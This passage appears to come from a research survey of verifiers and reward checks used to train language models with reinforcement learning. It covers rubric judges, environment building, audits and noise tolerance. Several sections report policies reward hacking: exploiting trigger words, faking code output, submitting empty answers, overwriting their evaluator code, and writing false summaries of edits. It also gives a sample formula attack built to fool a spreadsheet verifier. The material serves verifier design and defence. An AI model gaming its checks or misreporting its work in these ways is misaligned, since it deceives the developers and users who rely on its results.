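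The wrong credits limited the medical model's gains on HealthBench, whose physician-written rubrics were not used in training. The model trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge reached 31.6%.

Such different results would have been hard to predict from a test on fixed answers. The weak judge had a macro-F1 of 0.76 against medical experts' verdicts on a separate set of answers, and the strong judge had 0.80, about the same as the panel's members.

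Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three types, each accounting for roughly a third:

- The criterion had several parts, and the answer covered only some of them.
- The judge inferred a claim that the answer never made.
- The answer discussed the right topic but did not make the specific claim that the criterion required.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend asking the judge about each criterion separately, so that one verdict does not influence the next. Mahmoud and colleagues tried this on the medical answers that experts had graded, and agreement with the experts changed by less than 1.5 percentage points.

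They had more success at detecting when to stop training. They showed the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rose with the panel's scores and stopped rising at about the same time. The weak judge's scores kept rising until the end of training, so they didn't show when to stop.

### When the criteria leave something out

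With the strong judge, most of the credits were deserved, but the trained model's answers still got worse in ways that the rubrics did not measure. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare medical answers from before and after training. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. It also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

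| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The decline probably came from what the rubrics rewarded. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, and under 9% to avoiding errors and other faults. The model's answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Longer answers met more criteria, but they also contained more false claims. The researchers did not train with rebalanced rubrics, so they could not confirm that the imbalance caused the decline.

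A model may also earn much of a rubric's reward by knowing what the rubric's writer wanted. As graded by the panel, the untrained model earned 75% of the available reward when its instructions included the medical rubrics, compared with 25% without them. Training did not close that gap in the study.

The 78.4% figure depends partly on the panel's instructions, which were to rate conciseness, pay special attention to factual errors, and rate a long list with several mistakes below a short, accurate answer. Judges with different instructions might have penalized the long answers less. No physicians compared the answers, and the researchers ran each training setup only once.

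The effect was smaller when the same two models answered HealthBench questions. Judging without rubrics, the panel preferred the original model on 57% of prompts, excluding ties, and the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with 22.5% of their weight on avoiding faults. But the model had not trained on them, so this comparison cannot show whether physician-written rubrics would have prevented the decline.

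Even physicians can penalise only the mistakes they think of, so a harmful claim that nobody anticipated may not lower an answer's score. Where the physicians' rubrics did anticipate a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, Agnoli and colleagues found such a claim in 22.2% of Google's summaries.

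## How is a verifier built and tested for a domain that has none?

Most of the verifiers described so far started from something that already existed, such as developers' tests, contest answer keys or people's preferences. Nobody had a stock of automatically marked tasks for updating a company's cost spreadsheet or checking the documents in a takeover. To train models on such work, developers have to create the tasks, the simulated software the model uses, trusted solutions and the verifier. Companies often sell these together as a *training environment*.

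### Building the task and the check

The builder starts by choosing tasks whose result a program can observe. In *DocOps*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 210 tasks for editing Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF files. They began with 600 candidates, mostly requests from user communities, and rejected 118. Some of these needed outside services, while others set no clear limits on what to edit or offered no way to verify success. They also ruled out subjective requests, such as making a document look nicer, which makes reliable checks possible but leaves out work whose quality is a matter of taste.

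Every attempt must start from the same state, or the verifier will compare answers to different problems. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, resets the software before each task. In *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a checking agent builds each environment twice from scratch and compares the files, calendars, notes and emails in the two copies.

Next, the builder needs at least one trusted solution, which shows that the task is possible and gives the builder an answer the verifier must accept. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment companies and AI developers for Epoch AI's newsletter, and report that buyers worry about tasks no model ever passes, because these may be impossible. One remedy is a *blind solve*, in which a second person completes the task without seeing the first solution. Several interviewees also wanted a model to succeed at least 2–3% of the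 time, since a model learns nothing if all its attempts fail.

The check usually inspects the final state of the files and software, because an agent can reach a correct result in many ways. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) describes an agent that writes a plausible summary of its changes but never updates the workbook. A verifier that read only the summary would pass that agent. *ComponentBench* (2026) counts a change only after the agent has committed it, by pressing "Save" or "Apply" where necessary, and hides the target values from the agent.

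Writing these checks takes a lot of engineering. *DeskCraft* (2026) needed more than 300 checking functions for 386 desktop tasks. Some outputs, such as reports, can't be checked with fixed rules, and *SaaS-Bench* uses a judge model for those.

Finally, the builder tests the verifier on known good answers, valid alternatives, near misses and deliberate attacks. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that developers must design training tasks carefully to prevent reward hacking. One interviewee told Barber and Denain about a case in which a model could find the fix for a bug by looking up later versions of the code. An environment founder told them it takes "many many iterations" to check a grader against reward hacking.

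### A spreadsheet task from start to finish

In one *DocOps* task, the agent has to enter the total maintenance cost in cell I3 and the total operations cost in cell I4 of a workbook's Cost Tracker sheet. The correct totals are 9,125 and 3,385, and the agent must enter them as formulas so that they update when someone changes a cost.

The verifier opens the finished workbook and makes three main checks:

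1. Both cells start with "=", which marks a formula in Excel.
2. The formula in I3 uses SUMIF or SUMPRODUCT, functions that can add up only the rows in a chosen category.
3. The totals match those that the verifier calculates from the workbook.

The table shows how a builder might test this verifier. The cell ranges are invented.

| Type of test | Contents of cell I3 | Correct verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
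| Known good answer | `=SUMIF(C2:C40,"Maintenance",F2:F40)` | Pass | Live formula with the right total |
| Valid alternative | `=SUMPRODUCT((C2:C40="Maintenance")*F2:F40)` | Pass | Same result by another method |
| Near miss | `9125` | Fail | Right total, but no formula |
| Near miss | `=SUMIF(C2:C39,"Maintenance",F2:F39)` | Fail | Leaves out the last maintenance cost |
| Attack | `=9125+0*SUMIF(C2:C40,"Maintenance",F2:F40)` | Fail | The total never changes |

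The three checks give the right verdict on the first four. A verifier that ran only those checks could pass the attack, because the attack starts with "=", names an approved function and shows the right total. Changing one maintenance cost and recalculating the sheet would expose the attack.

The second check could also cause a false rejection. The formula `=F4+F9+F17` might add the right cells and update when a cost changes, but it uses neither approved function. Whether it should pass depends on whether the total should also update when someone moves a cost to another category.

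*DocOps* verifiers also check that the agent has left other parts of the document alone. An experienced reviewer independently judged 128 of the verifiers' decisions and agreed with 122. Of the other six, three were false acceptances and three were false rejections. In one false acceptance, the agent had put a presentation's slides in the right order but had also changed their dimensions, which the verifier did not check. In one false rejection, the agent had correctly removed a blank page, but the verifier required page breaks to be stored in a particular way.

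Jiang and colleagues also damaged 36 correct documents in five ways each, and the verifiers caught 174 of the 180 damaged versions. The verifiers caught all 72 deleted or corrupted files, which were easy to catch, and 102 of the 108 subtler changes.

### Calculations with answer keys

In the spreadsheet task, the verifier can calculate the right answer from the workbook. Other domains need another source of truth:

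| Domain | What settles the answer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Research calculations | An expert's worked answer | Experts make mistakes |
| Forecasting | The event itself | Waiting for it, and luck |
| Biology | A laboratory experiment | Time, cost and measurement error |
| Professional work | Experts, or records of what happened | Disagreement and missing alternatives |

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists. Each had to relate to current research and have an answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up. Contributors often took a problem from one of their recent papers and changed it enough to alter the answer, so they could reuse most of the original work. One contributor adapted a black hole calculation from five dimensions to four, which took about a day.

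Many of the answers were formulas, which physicists can write in numerous equivalent ways and with different symbols. The researchers supplied numerical values and asked for a number instead, because a judge model comparing formulas would add its own errors. One problem was originally to find the rate at which axions, a hypothetical type of particle, turn into light inside a solid. In the final version, the researchers specified the solid's refractive index, the axions' speed and other quantities, and asked for the rate at two axion masses. They later found that two of the 50 problems still left a convention unspecified, so they had to accept more than one answer.

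OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of less than $3 each. It initially appeared to have failed several more, but when the researchers consulted the experts who had set those problems, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions. Astra's answers to those problems were all correct, so training with the original answer key would have penalised correct answers.

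The researchers found these mistakes because Astra's answers differed from the answer key. If an expert and a model make the same mistake, comparing their answers cannot reveal it. A weaker model would be less useful for checking the experts, because most disagreements would come from the model's own errors.

The problem that Astra failed was to find an equation that produces a given curve. The problem's author started with the equation, which is a convenient way to get a trusted answer to a hard question. But Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the solution depends partly on a loose reading of the wording, so the failure may be due as much to the problem as to the models.

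An answer key also covers only part of a physicist's job. Physicists build theories, decide which questions are worth asking and turn those questions into calculations. Only the last of these produces an answer that a key can check. Some fields of physics rarely produce suitable problems.

### Forecasts and experiments

Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened, but one outcome cannot show whether a probability was right. If a model gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been good. *Strictly proper scoring rules* deal with this by giving a forecaster the best expected score only for reporting the probability it actually believes.

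One such rule, the Brier score, penalises the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a model that believes the chance of rain is 70%, the expected penalties are:

| Forecast | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 × 0.5² + 0.3 × 0.5² = 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 |
| 100% | 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30 |

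Luck still affects each score, so training needs many questions. Using past events avoids waiting for outcomes, but this works only if the model has not learned those outcomes from its training data and cannot look them up.

New ideas in biology have to be tested by experiment. If a model designs a protein to attach to a virus, someone has to make the protein and measure whether it attaches. Even if a laboratory could test 512 proteins a week, enough for one step of training like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, completing all 10,400 steps of such training would take 200 years. A contaminated sample could also make a good protein fail the test, and a protein that works in a test tube may not help a patient.

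*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) proposes a way to train a policy when feedback is slow. A second model predicts how each claim will turn out, and the policy earns an immediate reward based on that prediction. When the real outcomes arrive, the developer uses them to correct the second model.

The researchers tested parts of the idea on programming tasks, where running a program gives the true result. With a fixed predictor, the policy's predicted reward rose during GRPO training while its true reward fell by 90%. When they kept updating the predictor with real results for 10% of the answers, the policy finished with six times as much true reward. In a simpler experiment, checking the answers the system currently favoured was about ten times as efficient as checking random ones, which would matter a great deal if each check required a laboratory.

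These results are encouraging, but running a program takes few resources and gives an exact answer, unlike most experiments in biology. Training also relies on measurements of reality, and a policy can exploit a flawed measurement just as it exploits a flawed test. This weakens Reddy M and Karmakar's further argument that a model can only predict reality, not game it.

### Professional work

For much professional work, experts have to decide what counts as a good result. The startup Halluminate builds training environments for finance. Practising deal professionals wrote and reviewed the 88 tasks in its benchmark, using anonymised private-equity transactions (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*). In one task, an agent must revise a contract document using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes. The terms change along the way, so the agent has to follow the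 latest instructions and leave the other provisions alone. The best of seven leading models averaged 51% across the benchmark.

Expert answers are most useful where experts agree. HealthBench showed that two physicians can disagree on more than a fifth of verdicts even when they use the same criteria. Having several professionals answer independently would show which tasks have a clear answer, but would multiply the cost.

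A verifier can sometimes use outcomes from company records instead of an expert's opinion. *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue* (Shao, 2026) reports that the Paris company OOAK licenses emails, chats and project files and turns them into training environments. For example, OOAK can link an order for stock to the record showing whether the goods reached the warehouse.

Such records show only what followed from the decision someone actually made. If an agent chooses a different supplier, the records cannot show whether the goods would have arrived. A good outcome can also follow a bad decision. Records therefore work best when the agent has to predict or reconstruct what happened, and less well when it has to find a better course of action.

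### Who builds the environments, and what they cost

AI developers build some environments themselves and buy others. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 companies set up to sell them. Older data suppliers such as Mercor and Surge, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, have joined the market too. Most of these prices come from Barber and Denain's interviews in early 2026:

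| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task with its grader | $200–2,000, occasionally $20,000 |
| A simulated copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| A high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A contract with an AI developer | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive use of an environment | Four to five times the normal price |
| A licence for one company's records (OOAK) | $50,000 to $1 million |

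According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies. At $20,000 each, they would have cost several million dollars. Barber and Denain also cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. That is small compared with the roughly $19 billion OpenAI was expected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026.

In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup that had copied hundreds of business applications. Mercor's network of more than five million experts writes the tasks and verifiers, and Deeptune provides the software in which agents do the tasks, according to Riley (2026) in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*. Bespoke Labs, which has raised $40 million, simulates whole companies, including their code, support tickets and email, according to Dina (2026) in *Bespoke Labs raises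 $40M to train reliable AI agents*.

Some very small companies report large sales. Halluminate has nine employees and annualised revenue in the tens of millions of dollars. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, says its customers include four of the top five closed-source US AI developers. OOAK has about 30 employees and reports annualised revenue above $100 million, based on only two months of sales. This income may not last, because developers will need to buy fewer tasks if models can apply what they learn from one task to similar work.

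Environments also lose their value once models always pass their tasks. Wu estimates that Halluminate's environments must double in complexity every six to eight months to keep challenging the best models.

Barber and Denain cite an estimate by the company Mechanize that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training, so a faulty $200 task can waste 12 times its price. Interviewees said that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. One worried that contractors might secretly use language models to write the tasks.

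### How to audit a verifier

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) needed trustworthy verifiers to compare with model-written ones in *VerifierBench*. They began with 267 tasks from established benchmarks and wrote a set of test answers for each. Before running any verifier, they labelled every answer "pass" or "fail" according to how they had made it. A later section covers how the models did.

They then applied an audit called Verifier4Verifier, which has six checks. The last column shows how each could reveal a problem in the spreadsheet task:

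| Check | What the auditor does | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Runs the verifier on every test answer and compares its verdicts with the labels | It rejects the valid SUMPRODUCT formula |
| Repeatability | Runs it again from the same starting state | Its verdict depends on whether Excel has finished recalculating |
| Provenance | Links each verdict to the exact test answer and version of the verifier | Someone edited a workbook after recording the verdict |
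| Input-label consistency | Looks for identical inputs with opposite labels | Two identical workbooks have different labels |
| Trivial baselines | Tries verifiers that accept everything, reject everything or accept only the reference solution | There are no valid alternatives, so a verifier that accepts only one formula gets full marks |
| Mutation testing | Breaks one part of the verifier and looks for a changed verdict | There is no formula with a wrong total, so removing the third check changes nothing |

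A verifier can look perfect if the test answers are too easy, so trivial baselines and mutation testing are ways to check the test answers themselves. Jiang and colleagues damaged correct documents to see whether their verifiers would detect the damage. Mutation testing instead damages the verifier to see whether the test answers reveal it.

A test can miss the loss of one check if another check rejects the same entry. Without its check for "=", the spreadsheet verifier will still reject the typed number 9125, because that entry doesn't contain SUMIF or SUMPRODUCT. To test the "=" check separately, the auditor can remove the check for those functions from both the original verifier and the damaged one. The original will then reject 9125 and the damaged one will accept it. Yin and colleagues used the same approach for some of their tasks.

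The final benchmark has 222 tasks and 4,993 test answers, including 1,344 valid variations and 798 attacks. The researchers introduced 1,410 faults, and the test answers exposed all of them. But they designed these types of fault by hand, so the perfect score applies only to weaknesses they had thought of.

The audit excluded the other 45 tasks because of faults in the original benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks excluded | Fault |
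|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 35 | Counted skipped tests as passes |
| Terminal-Bench | 1 | Accepted an answer if the browser needed for the test crashed |
| Terminal-Bench | 1 | Gave different verdicts on the same answer |
| BFCL, a test of whether models call software functions correctly | 5 | Answer key contradicted the task's rules on optional values |
| SWE-bench Verified | 3 | Misread test results and gave full marks when it had counted no tests |

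The audit removed all 37 of the Terminal-Bench tasks it examined. Testing software may skip a test when, for example, a program that the test needs is missing. Terminal-Bench's software counted skipped tests as successes, even though a skipped test provides no evidence that the answer is right. The 35 exclusions come from one shared bug, which shows how a small error in shared code can undermine dozens of verifiers at once. They do not show how often models benefited from the bug.

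The audit excluded three of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks (6%), whereas OpenAI's audit implies that at least 16% of the whole benchmark is flawed. The rates likely differ partly because the audits covered different tasks, and partly because replay can reveal an overly narrow test only if someone has written a valid solution that the test rejects. The 47 remaining tasks have an average of only three valid variations each.

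### What still needs people or the physical world

Software can already rebuild environments, run test answers and introduce faults into verifiers. Models can also do some of the writing. In *Cowork-Gym* (2026), a model writes the verifier, works out the key expected results itself instead of relying on the reference answer, and tests the verifier on correct and failed attempts. A later section covers whether training with such environments works.

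People still have to settle what the task means. When a label and a verifier disagree, Yin and colleagues go back to the task's requirements to decide which is right, and they note that a label and a verifier that agree can both be wrong. If the requirements are unclear, more computing cannot resolve what counts as correct. For example, only the person who wants the spreadsheet can decide whether `=F4+F9+F17` is good enough.

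Human reviewers also catch mistakes that affect the whole task. One early *DocOps* task told the agent to edit the second slide of a presentation that had only one. The reviewer caught the error by comparing the instruction with the file. A model could make the same comparison, but Gupta and Joshi's survey suggests that models often miss the same things, so a model's approval is weak evidence that a task written by another model is sound.

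Using real company data requires people's permission as well as their judgement. OOAK's software replaces names and flags personal details, but its staff review every dataset, and the company that supplied the records must approve their release.

The information needed to check a forecast or a predicted experimental result does not exist until the event happens or someone runs the experiment. Better predictions from a model can reduce the number of experiments needed, but only new observations can show where the predictions are wrong.

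## How inaccurate can a verifier be before training fails?

Even a carefully audited verifier makes some mistakes. Training can tolerate many random errors, but if the policy can learn to cause errors, a verifier that looked accurate before training can ruin the model.

### What J measures

Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones. Correct answers then earn an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones earn 0.1. The difference, 0.7, is J:

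J = (1 − false-rejection rate) − false-acceptance rate

Because GRPO subtracts the group's average, only this difference matters. With a perfect verifier it would be 1.

The formula assumes that the verifier's errors depend only on whether an answer is right, so that every wrong answer has the same 10% chance of passing.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how GRPO behaves under this assumption. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so a correct answer's advantage exceeds a wrong answer's by J ÷ σ on average. This leads to three predictions:

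| J | Example of a verifier | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | Accepts 80% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones | The policy learns, but more slowly than with a perfect verifier |
| 0 | Accepts 90% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones | The policy learns nothing |
| Below 0 | Accepts 40% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones | The policy gets worse until it is almost always wrong |

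In this theory, training with any positive J eventually reaches the same accuracy as training with a perfect verifier. A J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps. The exact delay depends on σ, which changes with the policy's accuracy. By the same formula, with the verifier that has a J of 0.7, the policy learns at 70% of the normal speed when half of its answers are right, but at only 56% when a tenth are.

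With a KL penalty, verifier noise lowers the final accuracy as well as slowing training, because a weaker reward signal cannot move the policy as far against the penalty. Training longer doesn't make up the difference.

### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested their predictions by training a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems. Test suites supplied the true verdicts, and the researchers flipped some at random. They trained for 1,410 steps without a KL penalty and repeated each setting five times. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

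| J | False-acceptance rate | False-rejection rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Training stopped improving the model at J = 0 and destroyed it just below that, as the theory predicts. The experiment was too short to show whether the noisier runs would have caught up. Even if they would have, a developer with a fixed budget would end up with a worse model, because the noisier runs learn more slowly.

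False acceptances did more harm than false rejections in the two settings with a J of 0.3, which should have been equivalent if only J matters. The J ÷ σ formula suggests a reason. About 87% of the model's answers were wrong at first, so a high false-acceptance rate rewarded many wrong answers in each group. This made σ larger, and the average advantage of correct answers over wrong ones was only 0.68, compared with 1.56 when all the errors were false rejections. The difference is smaller in groups of eight, the size Rad and colleagues used, because many of those groups contain no accepted answer. The formula predicts that false rejections would do more harm if the model were right more than half the time, but it never reached that accuracy.

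*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) also found that false acceptances lowered scores more than false rejections did, with a smaller model and much less noise. Training without errors gave an average score of 48.4 across six benchmarks. Adding 10% false rejections lowered it to 47.8, and adding 10% false acceptances lowered it to 46.8.

Plesner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, with 16 answers per group, and flipped the verdicts for whole groups at once. When they flipped up to 20% of groups, the model's late-training score, roughly the share of tests its programs passed, stayed within about 1 point of the score from clean training. At 30%, it fell by about 2 points. At 40%, the best score during training was 8 points lower, and at 50% it was 30 points lower.

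Flipping a group reverses every advantage in it. If 30% of groups are flipped, 70% of the updates push the policy in the right direction and 30% in the wrong one, which leaves 40% of the clean signal on average. That was enough for the model to learn most of what it could. But these results do not prove that 20% noise is safe, because the validation set had only 90 problems and the 95% confidence interval at that level ran from 2.9 points worse than clean training to 1.8 points better.

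How errors cluster also matters. When Plesner and colleagues flipped the verdicts on 10% of individual answers, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864. When they flipped all the verdicts in 10% of groups, it fell to 0.891, although J is 0.8 in both cases. Individual flips scramble the ranking within a group, while group flips leave each group's ranking either intact or exactly reversed. The individual setting had only two runs, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

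Tolerance also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a Qwen model reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with no flips. In the same study, a Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped, although J is still 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower learning.

Real judges did worse than random errors would suggest. Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with judge models that read each program and predicted whether it would pass:

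| Verifier | Best score during training |
|---|---|
| Running the tests | 0.900 |
| Judge with 30 billion parameters | 0.871 |
| Judge with 4 billion parameters | 0.704 |

With the smaller judge, the policy's true score peaked early and then fell while the judge's scores kept rising, as in reward-model over-optimisation. Each judge had only one run. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If half the answers used to measure accuracy were right, 81% corresponds to a J of 0.62. Random errors at that level should only have slowed learning, so the judges' errors were probably not random.

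### Errors that a policy can learn to cause

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted specific faults in a verifier to see what each would do. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always calculate the right answer. The table shows the results for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model that started with an accuracy of about 21%:

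| Fault in the verifier | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a common formatting mark | 85.2% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% |

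The model started writing Python code followed by a made-up output, rather than just adding "python" to its usual working. These responses always passed, so training reinforced them and the model stopped doing the arithmetic.

The model put "Certainly" in front of mostly sensible working. This did less damage, but the reward no longer depended on getting the sum right. Once nearly every response passes, the advantages are zero and learning stops.

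J could not have predicted the collapse. The verifier with the "python" fault still accepted every correct answer, so its J never fell below 0. The theory fails here because wrong answers did not all have the same chance of passing. Those with the trigger always passed, and the policy could learn to write more of them.

Egashira and colleagues found that two things mostly decide the outcome: how often the policy uses the trigger before training, and whether the responses that contain it tend to be better or worse than average. They measure the second with the *conditional advantage*, which is the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to responses containing the trigger. They tested dozens of three-word triggers on another model, OLMo, including these:

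| Trigger | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The first phrase usually came with correct working, so the model kept doing sums even while it received rewards it hadn't earned. The second came from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. The third was as bad a sign as the second but much rarer, and it faded before the model learned to rely on it.

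A fault also has to be dependable to make training fail. When "python" triggered a pass only half the time, the policy did not exploit it and training was close to normal. Correct answers still passed every time, so answering correctly probably became the better strategy as the model improved.

A verifier's initial error rate can be a very misleading guide to how well training will go. One verifier rejected every answer in English, so its J was almost 0 at the start, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved as usual. Another verifier accepted slightly wrong answers, but only if they were off in one direction. It accepted fewer wrong answers at first than a verifier that allowed errors in both directions, but it trained worse models, perhaps because the models learned to give answers that were off in that direction.

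Policies also learn to exploit verifier faults that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to accept generic opening phrases. By the end of training against it, 94% of the policy's responses contained only "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the policy had learned to submit empty answers. When a policy could overwrite the code that evaluated it, it eventually did so in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

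Weak test suites have so far been less dangerous than these judges. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on MBPP problems whose tests accept some wrong programs with training on repaired versions. According to Gupta and Joshi, the weak tests raised the training reward by about 8 points but barely affected accuracy on new problems, and the undeserved rewards did not grow over 800 steps. A wrong program that passes one problem's tests rarely passes another's, whereas "Thought Process:" fooled the judges on almost every problem. This is reassuring for short programming exercises, but a more capable model might find tricks that work across many tasks, such as the hard-coded answers in Rajan's attacks.

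Errors in the answer key also do harm. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers replaced reference answers with the model's own mistakes. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A key that contains the model's usual mistakes rewards the same mistakes every time, whereas random flips favour no particular wrong answer. This difference helps to explain why some papers call noisy rewards harmless and others call them destructive.

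### Detecting exploited errors

The training program cannot detect these problems by itself, because a wrongly accepted answer earns the same reward as a correct one. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the information available during training is in general not enough to identify accepted errors, or to guarantee reducing them without also losing correct answers. Someone has to check a sample of answers by a more reliable method. In the paper's experiments, using such checks to correct the training updates reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers.

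How often training needs a perfect verifier depends on what is wrong with the imperfect one. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier on every tenth step, it mostly repaired the runs that had stalled, but preventing the "python" collapse took one on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working. If each answer needs an expert or a laboratory to check it, doing so on half of all training steps would defeat the purpose of an automatic verifier.

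### Why random rewards seemed to work

Training with random rewards can improve a model's accuracy, even though a verifier that decides by tossing a coin has a J of 0 and should achieve nothing. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), which Gupta and Joshi summarise, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. With random rewards, Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gain largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

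The paper's own explanation is based on the cap on how much a single update can change the policy. If the cap is 20%, one update can raise a token's probability from 50% to 60%, but only from 1% to 1.2%. Random updates could therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often solves problems by writing out code, which happens to work well for it.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues instead that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On this account, random rewards only helped the model learn the expected answer format, and it could then recall answers it had memorised. On newly generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data, random rewards brought no meaningful improvement.

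*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both explanations. It calculates that the effect of the cap is too small to teach the model anything, and it reports gains from random rewards in some models outside the Qwen family. It attributes these gains to the strength of the starting model.

Memorisation is the best-supported explanation for the original result, because the gain mostly disappeared on newer problems. It cannot easily explain improvements in other models, so the wider question remains open. Either way, a model's improvement during training does not prove that its verifier works. Developers can test whether the verifier contributed by training a second copy of the model with random rewards and comparing the two on problems written after the model's training data was collected.

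### Choosing answers after training

Verifiers also select answers after training. The model writes many candidates, and the user receives one that the verifier accepts. False acceptances matter even more here than in training, especially when correct answers are rare.

Suppose 1% of a model's answers are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 10 are right and 9 of those pass. Another 990 are wrong and about 50 of those pass. Only 9 of the 59 accepted answers, or 15%, are right, although the verifier's J is 0.85. The table shows what would change this:

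| Change | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| The verifier accepts every right answer | 17% |
| The verifier accepts 0.5% of wrong answers instead of 5% | 65% |
| The model gets 10% of answers right | 67% |
| The model gets 50% of answers right | 95% |

If its errors are random, the same verifier can still be useful for training. A right answer is 18 times as likely to pass as a wrong one, so the policy moves towards right answers over thousands of updates. A user who receives a single accepted answer doesn't benefit from this averaging.

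Trying repeatedly until an answer passes doesn't help either. More attempts raise the user's chance of getting an accepted answer, but the chance that this answer is right stays at 15%. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that this limit applies to real programming tasks. They used HumanEval's original tests as the verifier, then used the much larger EvalPlus test suites to check which accepted programs were right. Among programs that passed the original tests, those written by weaker models were more likely to be wrong. As a result, some models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made.

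Extra attempts can even make results worse if accepting a wrong answer does harm. Stroebl and colleagues gave each right program a value of 1 and each wrong program that passed the verifier a value of −4. The best number of attempts was then five or fewer for all four models they tested, even when computing was treated as free. Models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard problems, where programs that passed were more likely to be wrong. A verifier that never accepts a wrong answer has no such limit, which is why proof assistants work so well with huge numbers of attempts.

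Like the judge tests described earlier, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found that wrong answers by stronger models pass more often. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' result, which concerns the share of accepted answers that are right rather than the share of wrong answers that are accepted. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 5% of its wrong answers pass, while a strong model is right 80% of the time and 20% of its wrong answers pass. If every right answer passes, 69% of the weak model's accepted answers are right, compared with 95% of the strong model's, because the strong model makes far fewer mistakes.

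If a verifier gives scores instead of verdicts, selection becomes best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n candidates. Reddy M and Karmakar analysed a simple case in which scores and true quality both follow a bell curve. If the correlation between them is 0.5, selection achieves half the improvement it would with a perfect verifier. The imperfect verifier needs nearly 600 candidates to match a perfect one choosing from 10.

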